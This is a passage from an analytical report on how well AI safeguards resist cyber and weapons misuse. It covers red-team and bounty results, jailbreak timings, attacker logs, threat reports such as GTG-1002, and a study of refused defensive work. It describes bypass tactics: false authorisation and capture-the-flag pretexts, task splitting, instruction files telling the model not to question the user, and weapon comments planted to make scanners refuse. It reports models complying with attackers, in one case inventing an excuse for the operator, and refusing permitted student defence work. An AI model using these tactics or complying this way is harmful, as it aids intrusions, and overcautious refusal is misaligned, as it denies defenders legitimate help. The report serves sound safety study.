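The x's are the model's internal numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger it. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate exchange classifier also scores the conversation. The system then bases its decision on a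 weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

The next table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts per vulnerability | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
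|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 in 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 1 in 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in the cost of running the classifiers, which fell by a factor of almost 30. This can also help robustness, because a provider can afford to run them on all of its traffic.

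The final design's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design in a side-by-side comparison. This is a fairer measure of the gain in selectivity than their comparison with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be nearly an eightfold improvement. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, there was about a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate, so the final system is probably more robust than the older design, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The data can't establish whether the final system is more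 or less robust than the exchange classifier. Comparisons are also imperfect because the designs guarded different models and the bounty rules and questions changed over time.

A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is, by itself, weak evidence that none exists. Participants found none against the design that uses a small and a large classifier, but expert red-teamers outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

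Anthropic's researchers did all of this work on CBRN questions. The second version eased the trade-off between strictness and selectivity on a subject where it was already fairly mild. Even there, the errors fell more heavily on specialists. The 2025 classifiers caused a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Security professionals face the same problem as these chemists, but far more of their daily work resembles what the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5, whose safeguards do cover cybersecurity, was handovers to a weaker model in up to 5% of sessions. That is a hundred times larger than 0.05% of traffic, though the two aren't directly comparable because a session contains many requests.

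### How long government testers need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, tests safeguards in cooperation with the companies but doesn't sell models itself. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. They found one in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

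In two tests six months apart, the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get past a system's safeguards on requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to break the first system, because a publicly known technique worked on it. The second took them more than 7 hours, and they had to develop a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

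This is a forty-fold increase, but it compares only two systems. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a talk to other researchers, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that some of the latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak while others took around five hours, depending on the provider. Some of the forty-fold difference may therefore reflect who built the two systems rather than when. The subject of the request made an even larger difference. The same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

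These differences explain why people disagree so much about how hard jailbreaking is. A company can truthfully report strong safeguard results on biological weapons while users post screenshots of vile output from the same model. Davies himself calls time-to-jailbreak a "pretty rough metric".

More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, although one might expect them to recognise manipulation more easily. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attack in a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores account for less than 10% of the differences in resistance, a tiny effect next to a forty-fold change.

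The institute attributes most of the progress to the money and work that companies put into safeguards. If it is right, safeguards won't improve automatically as models become better at hacking, and a company that neglects them may sell a very capable model that is easy to misuse. Greater capability can even help the attacker, because a strong model may understand a language or code that the weaker classifier guarding it does not. Ball and colleagues proved that filters faster than the model have a related weakness.

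### Cyber safeguards in 2026

The institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Expert testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

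Six hours is close to the institute's longest published time for biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI had evidently put serious work into its cyber safeguards, since safeguards against many other categories of request had taken only minutes to break on earlier models. But a criminal group or a state agency could easily spare six hours of expert time. Because the jailbreak was universal, anyone who had it could have used it at every step of an attack, at least until OpenAI closed it.

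The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI and the firms it works with. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap overstates the improvement, because automated attackers had written the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier OpenAI models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

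Astra's score on cyber prompts was nevertheless the lowest of the five categories OpenAI tested. The other scores ranged from 94.7% for moderate violence to 98.3% for severe violence. Cyber misuse may be harder to block because the model must still help with a lot of similar legitimate work, though the prompts may also differ in difficulty between categories.

A high refusal rate can be a sign that a model also refuses legitimate requests. A jailbreak test contains only malicious requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-6 Sol, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the more capable Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

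OpenAI also attacked Astra with all of its safeguards switched on. One part of this automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), not counting the computing power for the attacking models. Jailbreaks from earlier tests produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. But further searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

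Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to bypass the safeguards against forbidden work and leave the model capable of doing that work. The criteria are sensible, but they might exclude a narrow jailbreak that worked once or one that made the model less capable, so lesser jailbreaks could still exist.

The UK institute's list of red-team posts includes a study of how Astra behaves in simulated networks, but no figure for how long it takes to jailbreak Astra or Fable 5. An independent figure would be valuable because the institute had broken the safeguards of every earlier system it tested.

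### Automated attacks

Human hours are becoming a less reliable measure of effort because testers increasingly use software to search for jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how the UK AI Security Institute's red team tested a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team's algorithm sent thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave step-by-step instructions. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

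AI models can also do the persuading. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues used four reasoning models as attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B). Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Each attacker held a conversation with another model and tried to talk it into giving harmful answers. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) reports an overall success rate of 97.14%.

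The 97% figure is an overall rate, which depends on which models were the targets and on how the researchers combined the results. For example, if a harmful request counted as answered once any attacker got any target to answer it, the overall rate could be close to 100% even if one target refused nearly everything. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an attacker has a 97% chance against any commercial model. It also provides little evidence about classifiers that run alongside a model, unless the targets had them.

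The experiment shows that an attacker needs less skill than before, because the attacking models were ordinary products or free downloads and planned the conversations themselves. Hagendorff and colleagues worry that each generation of reasoning models will be better at breaking other models' safeguards. The survey also describes attacking models that other researchers trained specifically for jailbreaking. Some had only about a billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary computer, yet they jailbroke much larger models.

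Automation replaces expert hours with a large number of requests, which gives the provider a chance to detect the attack. In Anthropic's tests, each high-risk vulnerability took between 53,000 and 198,000 attempts to find. A provider could easily notice and ban a single account that sent that many suspicious requests. An attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, as Sun and colleagues assume, but opening and maintaining them takes money and work that the red teams' tests didn't require.

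### The quality of jailbroken answers

A model that answers a forbidden question may still answer it badly. This is hard to measure directly, since grading a weapons recipe takes an expert and testing one is out of the question. Nikolić and colleagues, in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), found a way round the problem. They made a model refuse questions that have known correct answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke it and checked the answers. In one set of experiments, they gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B standing instructions to refuse such questions. They define the loss as

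jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

A tax of 0 means that the jailbroken model is as accurate as it was before it was trained to refuse, and a tax of 1 means that it gets everything wrong. The researchers include only successful jailbreaks, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer on a newer model, Claude Opus 4, using GPQA questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. By the formula above, these are taxes of about 56% and 34%. These figures understate the damage, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing alone gives 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

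The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, says its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The two findings are compatible, because the institute's testers kept working until they had a jailbreak that gave accurate answers, while Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that relied on heavy disguise. Disguise seems to lower accuracy by making the model spend effort on decoding the question and encoding the answer. A jailbreak that leaves the question in plain language can avoid most of that loss.

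Anthropic's first bounty programme supports this explanation. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the participants' prompts, probably because they had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on rewording questions to sound innocent, or on very long answers that happened to include enough of the key facts. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

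Safeguards can therefore reduce harm even when they fail, by forcing attackers to use methods that make the model worse. This protection is probably strongest against novices in chemistry and biology, who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In cybersecurity, an attacker can often run the code to see whether it works, and ask again if it doesn't. Bad answers still slow the attacker down and may put the hardest exploits out of reach, but they are less likely to mislead. Nobody has published jailbreak taxes for Astra or Fable 5 on realistic hacking tasks, although OpenAI measures the loss of capability when it rates the severity of a cyber jailbreak.

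### From testers to real attackers

Red teams have several advantages over outsiders. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute its monitoring system's written reasoning, unreleased prototypes, and models without some of their guardrails. It also switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others one at a time. Anthropic described its classifiers to the bounty participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed before they tried again. A real attacker has none of this help and may lose their account partway through. The published times therefore probably understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need when working alone.

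In other ways, the tests overstate the strength of the safeguards. A red team works for a limited time, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as a model is on sale. The hours in these experiments measure the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. Once one attacker shares or sells it, others can use it with almost no effort until the provider finds and blocks it. How quickly providers do so may matter as much as whether discovery takes 6 or 60 hours.

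Rewards also shape what testers look for. Anthropic's participants earned money once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to go further. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues observe that attackers target a system's weakest component, which in their test seemed to be the grading.

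A criminal can choose among many more weak points than a bounty participant, who has to attack one particular model. The criminal doesn't need to spend seven hours breaking one model's safeguard if another provider's model is good enough for the job and can be broken in thirty minutes. Splitting up the task or lying about its purpose may be even quicker.

The UK institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. This works only if attackers need the most capable models, or at least try to use them. Red-team experiments can't show whether they do, because the experimenters choose which model to attack.

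## Recovered logs and threat reports: how attackers get past safeguards

What is known about how real attackers get past safeguards comes mainly from conversations with models that attackers accidentally left where researchers could find them, and from providers' reports on the misuse they have caught. In the cases on record, attackers mostly lied about who they were and seldom needed the universal jailbreaks that red teams spend hours looking for.

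### What worked in the recovered logs

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini keep a log of users' prompts on their computers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of such logs from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes, and most of the models they used were closed commercial ones.

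Talos found that the user usually claimed to have permission and the model went ahead. One of the most common claims was that the user owned the system under attack, and in many cases the model asked for no proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and nothing like the elaborate disguises that bounty participants used against Anthropic's classifiers.

Attackers also got past safeguards by describing their work as a capture-the-flag competition, in which players break into practice systems, or as part of a bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Both are legitimate reasons to attack a computer. One Chinese-speaking operator kept telling a model that the work was a capture-the-flag exercise, although the targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The model carried out more than 4,200 actions, most of them typed commands,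 and found recordings that the operator could watch without an account. A later attempt to take over a server failed.

Other attackers used task decomposition, which defeats any filter that judges one request at a time. The most developed example is the attack toolkit Hephaestus, which the firm Oasis Security analysed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. It divides a break-in among more than a dozen AI agents, with 15 written playbooks for the different stages, and no agent is given the whole plan. The instructions deliberately use neutral verbs. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected, and the operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Splitting up an attack used to require someone who knew how the parts fitted together, but a toolkit like this supplies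 that knowledge.

Coding assistants can read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, and some attackers put excuses in this file that would then apply to every later session. A fraudster who was building a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency owners used one to tell the model that its user was a penetration tester, that all targets were "pre-approved" and that it should not question the user's intentions.

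Honest testers use the same kind of file. One workspace in the logs, which appeared to belong to a genuine bug-bounty researcher, had a file listing the systems the client had authorised for testing, those that were off limits, and the payment for each class of flaw. The model cooperated and helped produce more than 40 findings. A criminal could write an identical file, and the model could not tell the difference without checking with the client.

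### A denial-of-service tool and a bulk mailer

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working, often from many hijacked devices at once. One operator in the logs, who seemed to know little about programming, asked a model to build a tool for such attacks. The operator's cover story was that the tool would stress-test protection they had developed for home networks. The model wrote the tool after the operator answered its questions about the targets.

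The operator revealed the real targets while asking the model for repairs, complaining that bots were failing to connect and mentioning Android TVs. The operator also told the model to remove the authentication step. As more devices connected, the model began to object. The operator answered that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the strange network addresses were there "to simulate real traffic". The model kept objecting for a long time, but it had already delivered the basic tool, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions.

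Talos treats this as a failure of the safeguards, and it was one, but the model's objections still hindered the operator. The operator couldn't program and needed the model for every repair, so each repair meant another argument with it. Talos leaves open whether the operator ever got far enough to make money from attacks. A competent programmer would have taken the basic version and finished it alone. Before the model delivered the tool, the operator was already calling the tests attacks, which Talos says most stress testers don't do. That was a reason to ask for proof before going on, though refusing because of that word alone might have turned away some people who really were testing their own networks. Once the tool was in use, there was enough evidence to justify action against the account, but Talos doesn't report whether the provider took any.

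In another case, an operator had a model build and run a bulk mailer over five sessions. The system sent a "privacy policy update" to old email addresses to find out which ones still worked. It sent the messages in the name of Tubely, a social site from around 2010, and was designed for tens of millions of addresses.

The model at first reasonably objected that one of the lists consisted of BigBasket shoppers who had never signed up for Tubely, so a message about their "account" would mislead them. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator argued that the plan was legal, the model conceded the general legal point but kept its main objection. The operator then claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users and that these were their addresses. The model reversed itself and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also supplied an excuse the operator had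 not offered, that names like BigBasket were probably just internal labels for batches of Tubely's own data.

Most dual-use requests are hard to judge because the text leaves out the important facts. This one was easier because the operator had described the lists elsewhere as separate outside audiences. A model could have rejected the new claim by comparing it with that earlier description, without refusing any honest users. Providers can probably fix this kind of error more easily than the one in the denial-of-service case. The harm was also milder. The operator was sending spam, the messages failed a standard authenticity check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit them.

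### Uneven refusals

Some models in the logs did refuse requests. When one user asked for a test of a company's systems, the model answered that this would be illegal without authorisation and asked for a link to a bug-bounty programme or a written agreement. At other times, the user only had to repeat the words "bug bounty" to get the model to continue.

In some of a Brazilian operator's 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission or to make a form for stealing passwords. In others, a short statement such as "it's my own site" preceded attempts to guess passwords and get around a site's defences. The operator also had the model test passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that the server didn't belong to the target.

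This unevenness helps attackers, because after a refusal they can easily try again with a different story. If no story works, they can switch to a model without safeguards, as one operator did. Honest users don't necessarily benefit as much from explaining themselves. Campbell and colleagues found that a defender's statement of authorisation can itself trigger a refusal.

### How much skill the attackers needed

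Talos's other main finding is that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what the model's help was worth.

| Operation | Operator's skill, as Talos judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service tool | Little understanding of programming | Basic tool, then constant trouble with repairs |
| Password guessing on websites | Junior-to-intermediate tester, weaker as a developer | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, no successful login |
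| Bulk mail | Intermediate-to-advanced mailer, novice-to-intermediate developer | Large working system with persistent faults |
| Data theft through React2Shell, a publicly known web flaw | Intermediate at running intrusions, novice-to-intermediate developer | 9,180 systems on the target list, data from 54 |

In each case, the model wrote software that the operator probably could not have written alone, but the operators still did best at what they already understood. The mailer knew how email companies treat bulk senders and contributed several of the system's main ideas, but left the programming to the model and spent much of the time having it fix its own mistakes. Talos describes more skilled users who built pipelines to find zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

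The novices in these logs gained tools they could not have built themselves, but those tools often didn't work well. The people who found the model most useful were also the best able to get round its refusals. This complicates the usual argument that safeguards matter most against novices.

### Who leaves a log behind

The logs support only limited conclusions because Talos doesn't say how many logs or attackers it studied, or how often the models complied. Its statement that most actors could talk the models into complying is the judgement of people who read the material, and outsiders can't calculate a success rate from it.

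The sample probably overrepresents successful attackers. Someone who meets a refusal and gives up leaves a few lines of text, while someone who gets help may leave months of prompts, code and stolen data. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with an attack, safeguards stop 80 of them, and the other 20 each build something. Researchers who search the internet for exposed attack projects will find some of the 20 and almost none of the 80, so they could easily conclude, wrongly, that models nearly always comply.

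The logs also overrepresent careless attackers, though it is less clear which way this biases the evidence. Attackers who expose their own files are probably less skilled than average, so the logs may understate what a good attacker can do with a model. The most careful attackers may avoid commercial models altogether.

Talos often could not determine from the logs whether a bug-bounty user was working for a client or had made up the story, so some of the apparent bypasses may be legitimate work that the model was right to help with. Talos also doesn't say which model version did what, so we can't tell how well the newest safeguards would have worked.

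Even without a success rate, the logs show that simple lies worked repeatedly on products from several companies. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Cisco Talos, told Axios the lesson is that companies shouldn't "trust model guardrails". Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Google, which has the opposite interest as a model provider, also reports that a simple lie worked. An attacker asked Gemini to find flaws in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The attacker then posed as a competitor in a capture-the-flag exercise, received useful information and kept using the pretext for several weeks.

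In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini says it is hard to see how a model could help red-teamers and vulnerability researchers without also helping criminals who want the same work done.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI misuse began with the same kind of lie, when the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

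Their software also broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to decide what to steal.

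Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second, and on the large amount of data going in compared with the text coming out. This is good evidence that software was running most of the attack, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether it counted steps, requests or hours. In the two examples, the operator's share of the time is at most about 14%, which is roughly consistent with the estimate. But the examples leave out the work of building the attack software, which must have taken skilled people.

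The estimate also includes work that was of no use. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. People picked the targets and approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft, although Anthropic calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention".

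Outsiders have little to test this account against. Anthropic names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. It also sells the product it recommends to defenders in the report. The nearest thing to an outside check comes from Google, whose Mandiant teams investigate break-ins at other companies. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, ten months after Anthropic's report, Google's analysts had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. The two accounts are compatible, because GTG-1002's operators approved each major step, but Google's finding is a reason not to treat the campaign as fully autonomous.

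Anthropic says the pretext hid the group for long enough to get started, but the group's sustained, large-scale activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified organisations the group had attacked and worked with the authorities. It could observe only the group's use of Claude, so it can't say what the group did with other models, then or later.

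### The threat reports of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) in November. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the report describes a framework called exploit_agent that uses several AI models to examine software, develop attacks and carry them out with no person directing each step. Google said it had not previously identified attackers automating the whole process.

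Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by attack frameworks that anyone can download. A Russian espionage group, for example, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and other entities connected with European politics and got inside at least 14.

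Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which is hard to reconcile with Talos's finding about skill. Part of the difference must come from the samples, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they aren't typical, while Talos had only what careless people had left exposed. Anthropic's cases also seem to support a narrower conclusion. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that hunted for zero-days were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Claude did the work of a larger team for people like this, which is a serious change, but it doesn't mean that a beginner could have done the same.

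Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was building attack tools, found in 67.3% of the accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure covers only users Anthropic caught, and those it missed may well have behaved differently, since that is one way to avoid detection.

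The attackers in the September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its more capable and more heavily guarded models. This is what one would expect if strict safeguards kept attackers on weaker models, but Fable 5 was on sale for only the last part of the period the report covers, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get it, none of which worked. The group evidently thought the best models were worth a great deal of trouble, even though open-weight models are free to download.

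Other attackers care less about which model they use. Google describes a China-linked espionage group that used one program to send its requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex. A ban by one company would still have left the group with two models, and each company would have seen only part of the group's activity.

Attackers have also used safeguards to their advantage by triggering them deliberately. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli article on Google's September report, a criminal group placed comments about making biological or nuclear weapons inside its malicious code. When an AI-based security scanner reads the comments, its safeguards make it refuse the whole file, so the malware goes unexamined. A scanner that treated a refusal as an alarm would defeat this trick, but defenders would have to anticipate it.

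### What records and bans add

Using a commercial model, unlike a self-hosted one, leaves records with the provider. This is the best reply to the claim that safeguards do nothing to impede attackers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company uses such records to investigate suspicious activity and try to establish who is behind it. It also bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and shares what it has learned with governments and other companies.

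OpenAI's reports contain good examples, though they concern propaganda rather than hacking. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026). The operation, which also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines, had evidently continued despite the refusal, but the status reports gave OpenAI a written record of its progress.

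In a similar case, a Russian operation ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and that OpenAI found references to the think-tank in them. These reports also need careful reading, because the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. Researchers who recover such files can end up repeating false claims that attackers made to their bosses.

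Anthropic points out that a model provider may notice an influence campaign at the planning stage, while a social media company usually discovers it once the posts are circulating. Providers sometimes need outside help, as when Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

Detection is often too slow to prevent the first harm from a break-in. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. One of the attackers then used a stolen API key, a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense, for about three weeks. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

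Stolen keys make bans in particular less effective. The provider logs the attacker's requests under the legitimate customer's account, where the customer's normal traffic hides them. If the provider blocks one key, the attacker can switch to another. The victim also pays for the attacker's usage, and Google's analysts regard the price of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers.

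Some attackers avoid commercial providers' records by running models themselves. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* describes a China-linked group that broke into North American research institutions and set up open-weight models in their cloud systems to get round the restrictions on commercial models. According to ynet, this also gave the group free computing power. Such attackers can still leave traces. Google found an exposed server from which an automated operation was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. But finding such a server depends on the attacker's carelessness, whereas a commercial provider keeps records of every customer.

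Monitoring also hinders defenders less than refusal does. A provider can record a penetration tester's requests, and investigate the account if something looks wrong, without refusing any of them. Campbell and colleagues complain mainly about refusals, and a provider could address much of that complaint by refusing less and monitoring more. This would not fix the problem Talos found in the logs, which is that models are easy to fool. It would also allow some break-ins that a refusal might have prevented, because the fastest attackers in Anthropic's report needed only two or three hours, and some of them kept going for weeks.

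## Refused security work: competition records and a live incident

Threat reports describe what models did for attackers, but refusals of legitimate security work are documented less often, because an analyst who meets one usually rewords the question or does the job by hand without publishing a report. Two sources provide better evidence than the usual anecdotes. Researchers at Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from a student cyber-defence competition, and Hugging Face described how commercial models had refused to help it investigate a break-in.

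### The competition study

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. In a March 2026 study, Campbell and colleagues took requests that students had written for AI models during the competition and counted the refusals. The competition permitted all of this work, so the researchers treat every refusal as a false positive.

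Of the three 2024 models used, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. A defender who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama and uses it without modifying it will therefore still get some refusals.

Refusal rates varied even more by task. System hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into, had the highest rate at 43.8%. Malware analysis came next at 34.3%, followed by vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for log analysis, which means searching the records of a computer's activity. A question about malware might understandably set off a refusal, but hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work, and the paper doesn't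 explain why it had the highest rate.

The researchers also compared requests by their wording. They made a list of 11 attack terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and a list of phrases that suggest permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), "authorized" and "our network".

| Wording of the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an attack term | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack term | 11.2% |
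| Claims authorisation | 21.8% |
| Does not claim authorisation | 11.6% |
| Contains an attack term and claims authorisation | 50.0% |
| Contains an attack term but does not claim authorisation | 28.7% |

Models refused students who mentioned their permission almost twice as often as students who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned in training that people who claim to be security researchers are often attempting a jailbreak. The attackers in the logs Cisco Talos recovered did make this kind of claim.

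In those logs, however, the claim usually worked. The models in the logs may have accepted such claims more readily than the three in the competition study, and the logs overrepresent attackers whose stories succeeded. Students may also have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something they expected a model to refuse, in which case the request itself would explain much of the difference.

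The 50% figure deserves little weight because it is based on so few requests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack term, and that about ten of those also claimed authorisation. So the models refused about five of these ten, compared with 31 of the 108 other requests with attack terms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Campbell (2026) reports in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that had already happened. He gives no figure for this and adds that the effect disappeared when the request contained an attack term or a claim of authorisation.

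### What predicts a refusal

The models might have been reacting only to particular words. To check, Campbell and colleagues trained small programs to predict whether a model had refused a request, and gave each program different information about the request. One kind of information was an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an embedding captures roughly what a request is about, regardless of its wording.

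They scored the programs by AUC, the chance of rating a refused request above an answered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Information the program had | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and all of the researchers' labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding alone | 0.827 |
| All of the researchers' labels | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack terms and claims of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

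Requests with attack terms had 2.72 times the refusal rate of the others, but the terms hardly help to predict a refusal because they are rare. Nearly nine in ten of the refused requests contained none of them, so a program that checks only for the terms can't pick those requests out. On the study's figures, such a program would score about 0.54.

Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. For each refused request, the researchers looked at the ten requests with the most similar embeddings. Models had refused 32.7% of these, compared with 12.3% of the requests most similar to answered ones. Models still answered about two-thirds of the requests most similar to a refused one, which must make refusals hard for users to predict.

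Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful content and fail to reason about intent. The first claim is plausible, but the AUC doesn't establish the second. A model that weighed intent carefully would still refuse requests on some subjects more often than others, so an embedding of the request would predict its refusals too. Testing whether models can distinguish defenders from attackers would require requests from both, and the study contains no malicious ones.

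### How reliable the counts are

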